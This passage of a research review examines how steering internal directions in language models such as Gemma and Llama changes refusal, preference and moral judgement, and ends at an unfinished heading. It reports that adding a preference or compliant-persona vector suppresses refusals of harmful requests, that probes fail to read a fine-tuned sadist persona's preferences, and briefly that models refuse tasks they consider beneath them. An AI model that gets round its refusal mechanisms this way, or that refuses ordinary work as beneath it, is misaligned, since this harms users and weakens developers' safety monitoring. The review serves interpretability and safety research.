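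In the safety test, a language model judged at most 4% of the replies incoherent over the reported range, so Gemma was not simply producing garbled text. But the test was small, with 20 prompts at five levels of harm and 20 trials for each rate. A rate of 65% on 20 trials has a 95% interval of about 43 to 82%, and repeated trials of the same prompts would make the true uncertainty wider. The rise from zero is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain, and without the missing control it is unclear how much of the rise depends on this particular direction.

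The vector might also represent a general willingness to do what the user asks. This is unlikely in the choice test, because adding the vector to one task's tokens made the model favour that task over the other. In the safety test, the researchers steered the whole text, so liking the task and being generally willing to help would have had the same effect. The refusals of work beneath the model are some evidence against general willingness. The warnings about business prompts are stronger evidence, because the effect depended on which passage the researchers changed. A direct test would ask the model to carry out a harmful and a harmless request in the same message, and add the vector to the tokens of only one.

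Removing refusal gives a partial test in the other direction. Ensign and colleagues used versions of Qwen3-8B from which others had removed the refusal direction. These versions refused less, but with some ways of offering an exit, they left conversations without refusing up to 31% of the time, compared with 3% for the original. The wish to leave evidently remained when refusal was reduced, as one would expect if refusal depends on preference and not the reverse. But when asked outright whether they wanted to leave, two of the three altered versions left less often than the original.

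### The part played by persona

Gilg and colleagues also argue that the vector does not measure obedience to a persona prompt. They could use it to make the evil persona choose harmless tasks over harmful ones, and they had trained the probe without a persona prompt.

A change of persona could still explain the loss of refusal. When Gemma was given only the evil persona's prompt, it often ignored the prompt and refused as a harmless assistant. With the preference signal also raised, Gemma answered as the evil character, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 95%. The paper therefore describes the change in compliance as "downstream of the persona shift". But a shift to the evil persona can't be the whole explanation, because the same increase in the signal without a persona prompt raised compliance to 45%, while the judge's rating of how evil the replies were stayed at the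 bottom of the scale. If the assistant's persona changed in that case, it changed in some other way, perhaps becoming bolder or more obliging.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* tested an obliging persona in one Llama and one Qwen model with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a direction built by contrasting a compliant persona with its opposite. Steering along this direction cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 2%. But only 42% of the replies actually complied, and 56% were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so the drop in refusals alone would overstate how much more the model helped.

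The paper concludes that the model still computes a refusal, but that the persona prevents it from being expressed in the late layers. Its main evidence is that projecting out the persona direction restored Llama's refusals to 97%, while projecting out a random direction did not. But this result came from removing the direction at the same layer where it had just been added, which mostly cancels the intervention. Removing it at an earlier layer had no effect, and removing it at later layers worked less and less well. One would expect this pattern wherever the persona normally blocks refusals, so it reveals little about where that happens.

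In a more informative second test, adding the refusal direction after the persona steering brought back some refusals, but adding it before did not. The paper acknowledges that the earlier addition may have caused a separate failure.

The paper also treats the persona and refusal directions as nearly perpendicular, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Those values are more than ten times the size typical of random directions in models this large. With a cosine of −0.18, a push of 10 units along the persona direction lowers the component along the refusal direction by 1.8, so some of the lost refusals may come from directly subtracting the refusal signal. The results show that a model can have a working refusal mechanism and stop using it when another signal changes. That signal may be a tendency to comply rather than a whole character, because the persona was defined as compliant.

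### Where the preference vector stops working

Gilg and colleagues' steering results all come from Gemma. The probe predicted preferences slightly better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering along its direction moved Qwen's choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Stronger steering didn't help. The test used just ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts and may respond differently to steering. Until someone finds a direction that controls Qwen's choices, researchers can't tell whether its preferences can override its refusals.

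The vector also failed to transfer to a persona trained into Qwen's weights. The researchers fine-tuned the model to be a sadist, and its choices changed accordingly. The default assistant's probe predicted the sadist's preferences with a correlation of −0.10, and a probe trained on the sadist predicted the assistant's preferences with a correlation of 0.05. On their own personas' preferences, the correlations were 0.94 for the assistant's probe and 0.71 for the sadist's. In Gemma, where the personas came only from prompts, the correlations across personas were typically 0.4 to 0.7.

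Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B transferred to 11 fine-tuned characters, including a sarcastic one and a loving one, and predicted each one's preferences better than the original model's preferences did. The same was true for a twelfth variant, trained to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice, although the correlation was only 0.25. The sadist differed from these variants in its model, its training and the extremity of its preferences, and the experiments do not show which of these differences mattered. The probe's failure on the sadist is serious for safety monitoring because developers would most want to read a model's preferences after training had changed them unexpectedly. A probe trained on the default assistant might then give confident but meaningless readings.

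### Preferences that leave no trace in the text

In all of these experiments, the model could see what it was choosing between. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether a good or bad internal state can affect a later choice when nothing in the text reveals that state. They used short passages describing states such as contentment and dread to build a valence direction, which runs from negative to positive feeling. A model then wrote, without steering, several descriptions of two places with arbitrary names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They had the model process the same text again, steering it along the valence direction only during the passages about one zone. Then they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

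The words were identical in every condition, and only the stored results of the model's earlier computations, which it uses when producing new tokens, differed. In five of seven models, the more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured that zone. Asking which zone it would rather avoid reversed the effect. Random directions and directions for contrasts such as indoor and outdoor had much smaller effects.

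Gemma-3-27B, which Gilg and colleagues could steer almost completely, was one of the two models without a robust effect. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different directions and very different choices. But neither shows that a single kind of value signal works across all models.

The signal seems to be tied to the zone more than to the model. When the passages described a visit by someone called Maya, steering them moved the model's own choice by about as much as before, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models. Steering also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, who had visited neither zone, would choose. Gemma appears to attach a similar evaluation to options when it reads a pair of tasks.

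Berg and Kaiser did not test refusal, and no rule forbade either zone, but their study bears on rules because of when the effect arises. In OLMo-2-32B, whose training stages are all public, the valence direction was already present before any assistant training and hardly changed afterwards. It had almost no influence on choice at first, and only a small influence after the model had learned to imitate example replies. Most of the influence appeared during direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to make the better one more likely.

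Developers also commonly use this kind of training to teach refusal, by marking a refusal as the better reply to a harmful request. If the model learns both lessons as "produce what is rated good", that would help explain why a preference signal can affect refusal. Repeating the safety experiment of Gilg and colleagues on OLMo before and after that stage, with random directions for comparison, would test this.

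## Evidence for one shared scale of approval

The studies so far find directions for harm, refusal and preference that differ at least in part. These directions could still partly reflect a single scale that a model uses to rate anything, with "harmful", "forbidden" and "disliked" all describing its low end. The strongest evidence for such a scale comes from one study that found a common axis behind judgements of value and fact, and another that found that some models' ratings of grammar and price depended on moral worth.

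### One axis for "good" and "true"

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model answered A to support a statement or B to oppose it, or in a second version rated it from 0 to 9. The researchers computed the first principal component of the model's internal states at the last prompt token, which is the axis along which those states varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this component explained 26.3% of the variance, and a state's position along it correlated with the model's decision at 0.892. No other component's correlation reached 0.3.

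Lu and colleagues then asked the model whether claims about alphabetical order, such as "a" coming before "b", were right or wrong. They computed the main axis for this task too and measured each state's position on both axes. The two sets of positions correlated at 0.995. Simple sums gave a similar result (0.988), as did judging whether words were positive or negative (0.964). They call the shared axis the valence-assent axis because it seems to represent both what the model finds good and what it accepts as true.

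Steering along the value axis changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative. It also shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". Steering also changed the reasoning the model wrote before answering. To defend the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the steered model wrote that "i" comes before "h". On debatable claims, such as that aliens have visited Earth, the model went from opposing the claim to supporting it in both its argument and its conclusion.

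Much of this held in all eight models tested, which came from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each had a similar axis for both answer formats in its middle layers, and steering along that axis controlled judgements of value and sentiment. Steering against the truth made every model give more false but internally consistent arguments on factual questions. The alphabet version of that test covers only four models, all Qwen2.5, because the others scored below 80% without steering.

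Correlations between the value and truth axes varied more, from 0.741 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.999 in Qwen2.5-3B. In seven of the eight models, positions on the axis predicted the model's own answers about the alphabet better than they predicted the correct ones. Mistral-7B got only 51% of these questions right, yet the positions predicted its answers perfectly. The axis therefore follows what a model is about to affirm more closely than what is true, which is consistent with the term "assent".

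### How separate judgements can give a correlation of 0.995

The figure of 0.995 measures how closely positions on the two axes agree. The directions of the axes had a similarity of only 0.640 in Qwen2.5-14B (an angle of about 50 degrees), and the similarity ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across the eight models. These values are far higher than those for random directions, but the axes are clearly not the same.

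A model with separate judgements could produce both figures. Suppose its state has three parts: a moral judgement *m*, a factual judgement *f* and a verdict *y*, each positive or negative. Each question passes only the relevant judgement to the verdict. The states are then (*m*, 0, *m*) on value questions and (0, *f*, *f*) on factual ones, and the main axes are

value axis = (1, 0, 1)/√2

fact axis = (0, 1, 1)/√2

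The cosine between these axes is 1/2, but a factual state scores *f*/√2 on the value axis and √2·*f* on the fact axis, so the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. Steering along the value axis also raises *y*, which changes factual answers. The two judgements share only *y*, where the model stores the result of each.

On this account, the common axis is a format for answering yes or no. This is plausible because Lu and colleagues found the axis by reading the token just before the answer, using roughly equal numbers of statements that the model supported and opposed. The coming answer was therefore probably the largest difference between the states. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) adds some support. When the prompt ended with the cue "Answer", asking a model whether a statement was correct changed the direction that separated true from false statements. Without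 the cue, the direction stayed close to the one for the bare statement.

### Moral worth in ratings of grammar and price

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) report in *Value Entanglement* that a model can confuse two kinds of judgement, which a shared format does not explain. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very wrong to very good, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In the resulting 68 sentences, moral worth and grammar vary independently. Another 68 sentences combine the same actions with a cheap or expensive object in the background. For example, the narrator donates a kidney and notices a watch on the nurse's wrist, which costs $25 in one version and $7,500 in another.

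People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), while Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of the two correlated at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to an ungrammatical sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water.

The table gives correlations for some of the roughly 35 models tested.

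| Model | Grammar ratings and moral worth | Price ratings and moral worth | Price ratings and real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

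Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also kept the ratings separate, as did some open models, including GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5. Parameter count did not predict which models mixed them. GPT-5.4 nano and mini have the same version date, but only nano's price ratings followed moral worth. Models can evidently keep these kinds of value separate, though many do not.

Another possible explanation is that the model gives low ratings to anything unusual, including both sentences about terrible acts and ungrammatical sentences. Cho and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B by choosing sentences at each level of grammaticality to which the model assigned about the same low probability. The correlation between its moral and grammatical ratings was still 0.40.

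### A leak in one direction

Qwen2.5-7B does mix moral judgment into its other ratings, but not in the pattern a single scale would produce. Its moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at only 0.06 with people's grammar ratings. If the model had one scale of goodness, bad grammar should have lowered its moral ratings just as wrongdoing lowered its grammar ratings. The model must have at least two signals, and the moral one also affects its ratings of grammar and price.

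The two kinds of confusion also occur separately. Moral worth affected Gemma-3-27B's grammar ratings, but the model had little trouble with prices, while Qwen3-14B showed the reverse pattern. One overall scale would tend to produce both kinds of confusion in the same model. Part of the price effect may come from the prompt, which asked for "the value of the purchasable good" and put objects worth almost nothing at −10. A weaker model could easily mistake this for a request to rate how good the sentence is.

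The researchers computed a direction inside the models for each kind of value, using a difference in means, and measured each sentence's position along it. In Qwen2.5-7B, positions on the moral and grammar directions correlated at up to 0.75. Positions on the moral and price directions correlated at 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17, even though the model's price ratings rose with moral worth. If one approval scale ran through the whole network, the correlation should not change sign between layers.

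The internal overlap is still evidence that a shared answer format is not the whole explanation. The projections came from the sentences themselves, apparently without a question to answer, and models without assistant training showed similar correlations. Embedding models, which turn text into vectors and give no answers, also showed an overlap. This last result is weak because the grammar direction in OpenAI's embedding model barely measured grammar, correlating at only 0.14 with people's grammar ratings.

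### How reversing the moral direction reduced the confusion

Cho and colleagues then changed the moral direction while the models rated grammar and price. Projecting it out in the usual way did not reliably affect even the moral ratings. They therefore subtracted the component twice:

h → h − 2r(r·h)

With *r* = (1, 0), this turns the state (3, 4) into (−3, 4), reversing the component's sign without removing it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and grammar ratings improved in the middle layers. Agreement with people's moral ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Ratings of animals' size, included as a control, did not change consistently.

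The paper describes this as removing moral information, but reversing the moral judgement should not by itself make grammar ratings more accurate. If a rating is *g* + *m*, where *g* is the judgement of grammar and *m* is the moral judgement, reversing *m* gives *g* − *m*. The rating is as distorted as before, but now favours sentences about wrongdoing.

The improvement makes sense if moral information also reaches the rating by other routes. Suppose the chosen direction carries a share *a* of it and other routes carry a share *b*. The rating is then *g* + (*a* + *b*)*m* before the reversal and *g* + (*b* − *a*)*m* after it. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.6, reversing the direction reduces the distortion from 1 to 0.2, whereas removing it would leave 0.6. The moral ratings are consistent with this account, because they still correlated positively with people's ratings after the reversal. So the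 repair probably worked by making one source of moral information cancel another. The improvement also counts against a single scale, since interfering with one should have made the grammar and price ratings worse along with the moral ones.

### Reversing the meaning of the answers

Neither study reversed what the answers meant. In Lu and colleagues' study, A always meant support and 9 always meant full support. In Cho and colleagues' study, 10 was always the moral, grammatical or expensive end of the scale. A signal that pushed a model towards "yes" or towards high numbers would therefore look like approval. The reply inversion test of Zhao and colleagues has a related weakness.

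Swapping the meanings of answers A and B would show whether the axis represents the answer or the judgement. If A meant "oppose" and steering towards approval still produced A, the axis would represent the answer; if steering produced B, it would represent the judgement. For grammar, researchers could ask for a score that rises with the number of errors. If the model's moral disapproval affected its judgement of grammar, sentences about wrongdoing would get higher error scores. If disapproval only pulled the model towards low numbers, those sentences would get lower error scores.

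*From Directions to Cones* (2025) found that steering along truth directions worked about equally well whether models answered "yes" and "no" or "true" and "false". When free to choose their words, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein". The steering is therefore unlikely to be a push towards one particular word, but a push towards a general "yes" would give the same results, because the answer words were changed without being reversed.

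Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, did reverse what the answers meant, using several of the models that Lu and colleagues had studied. They asked the models whether a proposed answer was correct, and took the difference between the mean states for correct and incorrect answers as a direction. Just before the reply, scores along this direction separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.815. Swapping the letters A and B made little difference, but the AUC fell to 0.640 when "No" meant correct, and to 0.650 when the question was whether the answer was *incorrect*. On trivia questions in Qwen2.5-14B, the model in which Lu and colleagues found their axis, the negated question gave an AUC of 0.174. Wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones, as one would expect if the scores followed whether the model was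 about to say "Yes".

The model's internal states still contained the judgement. The researchers compared states for the same input under different instructions, found about eight directions that captured the differences, and removed these from the direction they used to read correctness. The AUC recovered to 0.781 when "No" meant correct and to 0.802 for the negated question. Removing directions found only from negated questions about logical entailment and safety worked almost as well. This is good evidence that different kinds of judgement share some of the mechanism for expressing an answer.

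That machinery acts mostly in the later layers. Halfway through the network, the AUC was about 0.78 regardless of what "No" meant or whether the question was negated. For both altered versions, it was still 0.756 at three quarters of the depth, then dropped to about 0.64 at nine tenths.

The effect of steering changed with depth in a similar way. Halfway through the model, adding the direction raised the score of the letter that meant "correct" by 0.61 when that letter was A and by 0.49 when it was B. If the effect is a push towards "correct" plus a push towards A, the push towards "correct" is half the sum of these numbers (0.55) and the push towards A is half their difference (0.06). At three quarters of the depth, the same calculation gives 0.88 and 0.42, so the letter mattered much more. At nine tenths, the direction favoured A even when B meant "correct".

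These results limit how much a late effect of the answer format can explain. Lu and colleagues took their axis from about 60% of the way through Qwen2.5-14B, where the meaning of the answer words probably has some, but not most, of the influence. A late effect on the final word also doesn't easily explain the steered reasoning, because the model wrote false claims before answering. However, Lu and colleagues steered every token, which could have altered each claim as the model wrote it.

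A better explanation is that several judgements feed into a shared verdict, which the model later turns into words. The three-part model above works equally well if *y* is this verdict. To distinguish a shared verdict from one scale of approval, researchers could use true statements about bad things, such as "Malaria kills many people." They would ask the model in one prompt whether the statement is true and in another whether what it describes is good. A verdict should be positive for the first question and negative for the second, while a fixed scale of approval would place the statement at about the same point both times.

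### The missing question about permission

Neither study varied whether an act is allowed independently of whether it is desirable. Lu and colleagues' statement about abortion combines the two, although someone could oppose a practice and still think it should be legal. Their axis may show that models express both opinions in the same way, but it can't show that models have only one opinion.

Cho and colleagues' sentences already include some cases where morality and legality can differ. One narrator shelters refugees "despite legal consequences", which people would generally rate as good although the law forbids it. Another takes credit for a colleague's work, which is wrong but often legal. The researchers asked for ratings of morality, grammar and price. Adding a question about legality, with enough sentences of both kinds, would test whether moral worth affects judgements of permission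 as it does judgements of grammar.

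## Moral rules and good outcomes

Deontology, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, judges an act by whether it conforms to a duty, while utilitarianism judges it by the good and harm it does to everyone affected. The two theories often condemn the same acts. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives the example of deceiving a friend. A Kantian objects that deception treats the friend merely as a means, and a utilitarian objects that the lie does more harm than good. The two theories disagree about a lie that saves a life, because it breaks the rule against lying but has a good outcome.

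A model that distinguishes rules from outcomes should be able to represent both facts about that lie. Testing this requires acts of all four kinds below.

| Act | Breaks the rule | Turns out badly |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend for money | Yes | Yes |
| Returning a lost wallet | No | No |
| Lying to save a life | Yes | No |
| Giving a scarce drug to the first in line, not to a child who would gain far more years | No | Yes |

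As with permission and preference, the first two rows alone can't separate the two properties.

### A direction for the style of a question

Shi's crossed experiment found one direction for the style of a moral question and another for the verdict. It used 1,452 examples, most of them from three collections of moral scenarios. The two styles were rule questions, which cite a norm and ask whether an action is acceptable given that norm, and outcome questions, which ask, "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved, is this action acceptable?" In Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, positions along the style direction correlated with style at 0.88 to 0.98, and positions along the verdict direction correlated with the verdict at 0.86 to 0.91.

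This design varies the kind of question independently of the verdict, but it does not vary whether an action breaks a rule independently of whether it turns out badly. In the main dataset, the rule and outcome questions about a scenario have matching correct answers, so only the first two rows of the table appear. A model with a single general representation of right and wrong would produce the same two directions, provided it also represented which kind of question it was answering.

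The steering results do not separate the directions as cleanly as the readings do. Shi measured the log-odds that Qwen would answer "acceptable" or "yes" rather than "unacceptable" or "no". On rule questions whose correct answer was "acceptable", steering along the style direction raised the log-odds by 2.0, which multiplies the odds by more than seven. Steering equally hard along the verdict direction raised the log-odds by only 1.1 on those questions and lowered them by 0.4 on the matching outcome questions. A direction that controlled the verdict should have moved it more than the style direction did, and the same way for both styles.

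Even the sign of the style effect is uncertain. Shi's main results show a rise of 2.0 on the rule questions, but the layer-by-layer results show a fall of 1.1 for what appears to be the same intervention at the same layer and strength.

Shi also wrote ten pairs of questions that do separate rules from outcomes. In one, a doctor has a single dose of a drug, and a 70-year-old is ahead of a child on the waiting list. Giving the dose to the older patient is acceptable under a first-come-first-served rule but unacceptable when judged by outcomes, because the child would gain 60 or so extra years of life. Steering along the style direction raised Qwen's score on the rule questions from four out of ten to seven, but changed none of its answers to the outcome questions, where its score was already eight.

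Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have changed answers to both kinds of question. But in the drug example, "acceptable" is the right answer to the rule question and the wrong answer to the outcome question. If most of the pairs work this way, a general push would correct mistakes on the rule questions and not change outcome answers the model was confident about. The difference between three changes in ten and none in ten could also easily be due to chance.

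### New wording

Counting words was enough to identify the style of every question in the original test. Shi again compared the probe with classifiers that used only the text, this time on 32 handwritten items with new phrasing.

| Classifier | Original test | Correct on the 32 new items |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of single words | 100% | 16 |
| Counts of word pairs | 100% | 14 |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 100% | 19 |
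| Handwritten list of keywords | 88% | 24 |

The probe got 19 of the new items right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. The probe beat the stronger word-count classifier by 0.094, or three items. Shi reports this gap as 0.156, which is the gap to the weaker classifier. The keyword list did better than the probe and both classifiers.

Shi also trained the probe on three sources of questions at a time and tested it on the fourth. It scored 90 to 100% on three of the sources but 51.7% on the deontology questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements. In those questions, the rule and outcome versions both open with an excuse, such as not bathing the dog because it has a grooming appointment. The rule version then asks whether the excuse justifies setting aside a moral rule, and the outcome version asks whether the circumstances make the action acceptable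 "despite the general prohibition". The low score is partly due to the questions, since both versions are about exceptions to a rule. But it also suggests that the probe's success on the other sources depended on the opening words.

When a prompt did not specify a style, the model's position along the style direction did not predict whether it then reasoned from rules or from outcomes (correlation −0.06). Shi therefore claims only that models are sensitive to how a moral question is framed, and leaves open whether they have internalised different ways of moral reasoning.

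### Five kinds of moral question

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) compared more kinds of moral judgement in larger models. They used six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and the five parts of ETHICS, which cover deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and common sense. For each part, they trained a probe to predict the correct answers from the model's states, then tested it on the other parts. They reasoned that if models had a single scale from good to bad, every probe should transfer about equally well.

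In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe got 67% of the virtue questions right, while the common-sense probe got 51% of the justice questions right, which is chance. The researchers conclude that models represent the moral frameworks differently but not independently.

The uneven transfer counts against a single direction that gives the answer to every moral question. It is weaker evidence about moral theories, because the five parts require different judgments. The utilitarian questions are about which of two events is preferable, and the virtue questions are about whether a person's behaviour shows a certain trait. A model could put cruelty at the bottom of a single moral scale and still answer "yes" when asked whether an act was cruel. A probe for approval would therefore fail on such questions even if the model had no other moral scale.

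The probes also made wrong predictions with high confidence, which the paper attributes to features that the frameworks share. But a linear probe assigns high confidence to any state far enough from its boundary, whether or not the state resembles its training examples.

The researchers then looked for cases where the deontology and utilitarianism probes disagreed. If the probes give probabilities *p* and *q*, the conflict score is

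C = |p − q| × min(2|p − 0.5|, 2|q − 0.5|)

With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.10, the gap is 0.85 and the less confident probe has a confidence of 0.8, so the score is 0.68. In three models, higher scores went with less consistent answers when the model answered the same question ten times, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36. This might mean duties and consequences pull the model toward different answers, but hard questions could cause both the disagreement between probes and the inconsistent answers, and the researchers did not control for difficulty.

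Later checks by Xu and colleagues weaken the case further. The probes' predictions for a question correlated poorly with their predictions for a paraphrase of it. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred answer A or answer B, but did not make its moral judgements more accurate. Xu and colleagues therefore accept that the probes may have partly learned how each part of the benchmark was written.

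### Requesting a theory and steering towards one

Xu and Sun later tested whether a direction built for one moral theory controls a model's use of that theory. They gave moral dilemmas to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and had another language model score each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it applied Kantian reasoning and, separately, utilitarian reasoning. Replies got no credit for naming a theory without applying it.

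Telling a model to use Kantian or utilitarian theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, and the two requests produced scores that differed by 0.74 to 0.98. For each theory, the researchers also built a steering vector, the difference in means between prompts that asked the model to apply the theory and neutral requests for a decision and reasons. The two vectors had nearly the same effect on both scores. At the higher of two steering strengths, 5 to 31% of the paired replies were identical word for word.

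Their explanation is that the vectors mostly have the same content. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part *s* plus or minus a distinctive part *d*:

Kantian vector = s + d

utilitarian vector = s − d

If the shared part *s* is (4, 0) and *d* is (0, 1), the vectors *s* + *d* and *s* − *d* are (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their cosine is 0.88, and *d* makes up only 6% of the squared length of each, close to the 5 to 8% that Xu and Sun found. The shared part resembled the effect of a general instruction to apply some ethical framework. Vectors built in the same way for optimistic and pessimistic tones had a smaller shared part and did separate the two tones.

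Steering along *d* alone recovered about a tenth of the effect of the instruction, but so did steering with a random vector of the same size as the full vectors. At greater strengths that kept the text coherent, *d* recovered a quarter to four tenths of the effect, and a random direction recovered at most an eighth. A small part of the distinction between the theories therefore seems to lie along *d*. The researchers also replaced the state at the last prompt token, at every layer, with the state from a prompt that requested a theory. This recovered at most a tenth of the effect, so the model must keep using the instruction's tokens as it writes. A probe that reads only the last prompt token, as Shi's does, could miss much of what separates the theories.

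The main comparison in these experiments used only eight dilemmas, later extended to 32, and the two models that scored the replies agreed only weakly about Kantian reasoning. But other studies also find a large shared component. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that six moral systems have distinguishable directions across 13 models, but that these directions can substitute for one another in steering. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six kinds of moral concern, including harm, fairness and authority. The probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts.

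*Where Paths Split* (2026) edits selected parts of a network to move its reasoning between utilitarianism and deontology. According to Xu and Sun, the paper measures success by which framework a reply names, which is an easier test than whether the reply applies that framework.

Models tend to mix moral theories unless they are told to use one. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had three models reason about moral questions in four steps. The dominant framework changed from one step to the next 55 to 58% of the time. These figures probably overstate the switching. A scoring model divided 100 points among five frameworks, and the dominant one typically received only about 35, so a small shift could replace it. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, restricting this structured reasoning to a single framework lowered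 accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%. A model's ordinary moral verdict is therefore a poor measure of which actions it classifies as forbidden by a rule, because the verdict usually also reflects considerations about outcomes.

### When "must" sounds like an obligation

If models recognise rules mainly by their vocabulary, adding a word such as "must" should make them misclassify ordinary sentences as rules. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested this by adding "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that described no real duty. They asked models whether each sentence was "deontic", meaning that it concerned an obligation. GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences as deontic and 98% of the altered ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 0% to 54%. Negated forms such as "must not" had about the same effect.

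People also responded to the words, but much less. On a scale from 0 to 5, their average rating of obligation in everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. GPT-4o also missed obligations that people recognized. Its average rating for sentences that described duties without using any of the keywords was 0.30, compared with 3.11 for people.

Part of this may be a misunderstanding of the question, because "You must carry an umbrella" does express an obligation, even if nobody is obliged to carry one. When the researchers asked instead whether a sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the keywords. Other models still answered yes more often when the keywords were present.

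The words also had no consistent effect on a task closer to moral reasoning. The models read 110 scenarios in which something prevented a person from meeting an obligation, and had to say whether the obligation still held. Adding "must" made little difference. When the models were given four worked examples and asked to explain their reasoning, they called 28% of the altered everyday sentences obligations on average, down from 88%, while their judgements of real duties hardly changed. So the vocabulary strongly affects how models label a sentence, but they can learn to discount it when the task makes clear what counts as an obligation.

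Models write these words less often than people do. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) counted 9.7 of them per 10,000 words in stories by Claude and 7.6 in stories by GPT-4o, compared with 25.7 in stories by people. How often a model writes "must" is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the word affects it.

### What assistant training changes

An informal study posted on a forum examined how models represent legal principles before and after they are trained as assistants. For 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases, Claude scored how much each of five principles, such as free expression and due process, had driven the decision. Regressions could predict these scores from the internal states of most of the assistants, but not from those of the same models before that training. The Qwen family was an exception.

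This suggests that training as an assistant creates or sharpens legal concepts, but the prompts may also explain the result. They listed the five principles and asked for a ruling, and the regressions used the last token before the reply. An assistant is probably preparing its ruling at that point, while a model without such training may not treat the text as a request. Steering was also unreliable. Steering towards a principle introduced it in 11 of 25 opinions but made it less prominent in four, and steering away from a principle removed it in five but made it more prominent in seven. A model could also recognise that a dispute concerns free expression without representing that the law forbids a government to restrict it.

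A comparison of the original Gemma-3-4B with the version trained as an assistant suggests that training can also change how a model uses information it already has. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) describes 100 fictional moral dilemmas in both sympathetic and condemning terms. A probe identified the framing with 92% accuracy in the original model and 97% in the assistant. But when the models judged the act, the framing had almost no effect on the original model's preference for "yes" over "no" and a very large effect on the assistant's. Here too, the original model may not have been answering the question.

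*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* likewise reports that its shared moral signal is present before any assistant training, and that learning to imitate example replies changes it more than later preference training does. By contrast, Berg and Kaiser found that their valence direction in OLMo-2-32B gained most of its influence over choices during preference training. The two studies measured different things, but they raise the possibility that moral judgements and preferences acquire their influence at different stages of training.

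### Rules without rule words

None of these studies has found an internal signal for prohibition that clearly goes beyond the vocabulary of rules. Shi's probe came closest to a direct test, and it did worse than a list of keywords. The models' behaviour is better evidence that they understand the distinction. When Xu and Sun asked for Kantian reasons, the models gave reasons based on duty and dropped those based on welfare, and using the right terms alone earned no credit. The models must compute that difference somewhere, even though researchers have found only a weak signal for it along any single direction.

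A stronger test would use the last two rows of the table, where an act breaks a rule but turns out well or keeps a rule but turns out badly. The researchers would state each rule without words such as "must" or "forbidden", by describing a practice that everyone in the story treats as binding. They would train one probe to detect broken rules and another to detect bad outcomes, then test both on rules worded differently. The rule probe should still classify the lie that saves a life as breaking a rule, and steering along its direction should change the model's answer to "does this break the rule?" but not to "does this turn out badly?" If both results held, the model would have a representation of prohibition that the wording of the rules could not explain.

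## What is allowed and what is likely

Before developers turn a language model into an assistant, they train it only to predict text. Nothing in that training labels an act as forbidden, so a model may learn to represent forbidden acts partly as things people don't do. But some forbidden acts are common, such as speeding, and some allowed acts are rare, such as chilling a drink with snow. If a model's rules were only estimates of what is likely, any context that made a forbidden act likely would weaken the rule against it.

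### Four kinds of event

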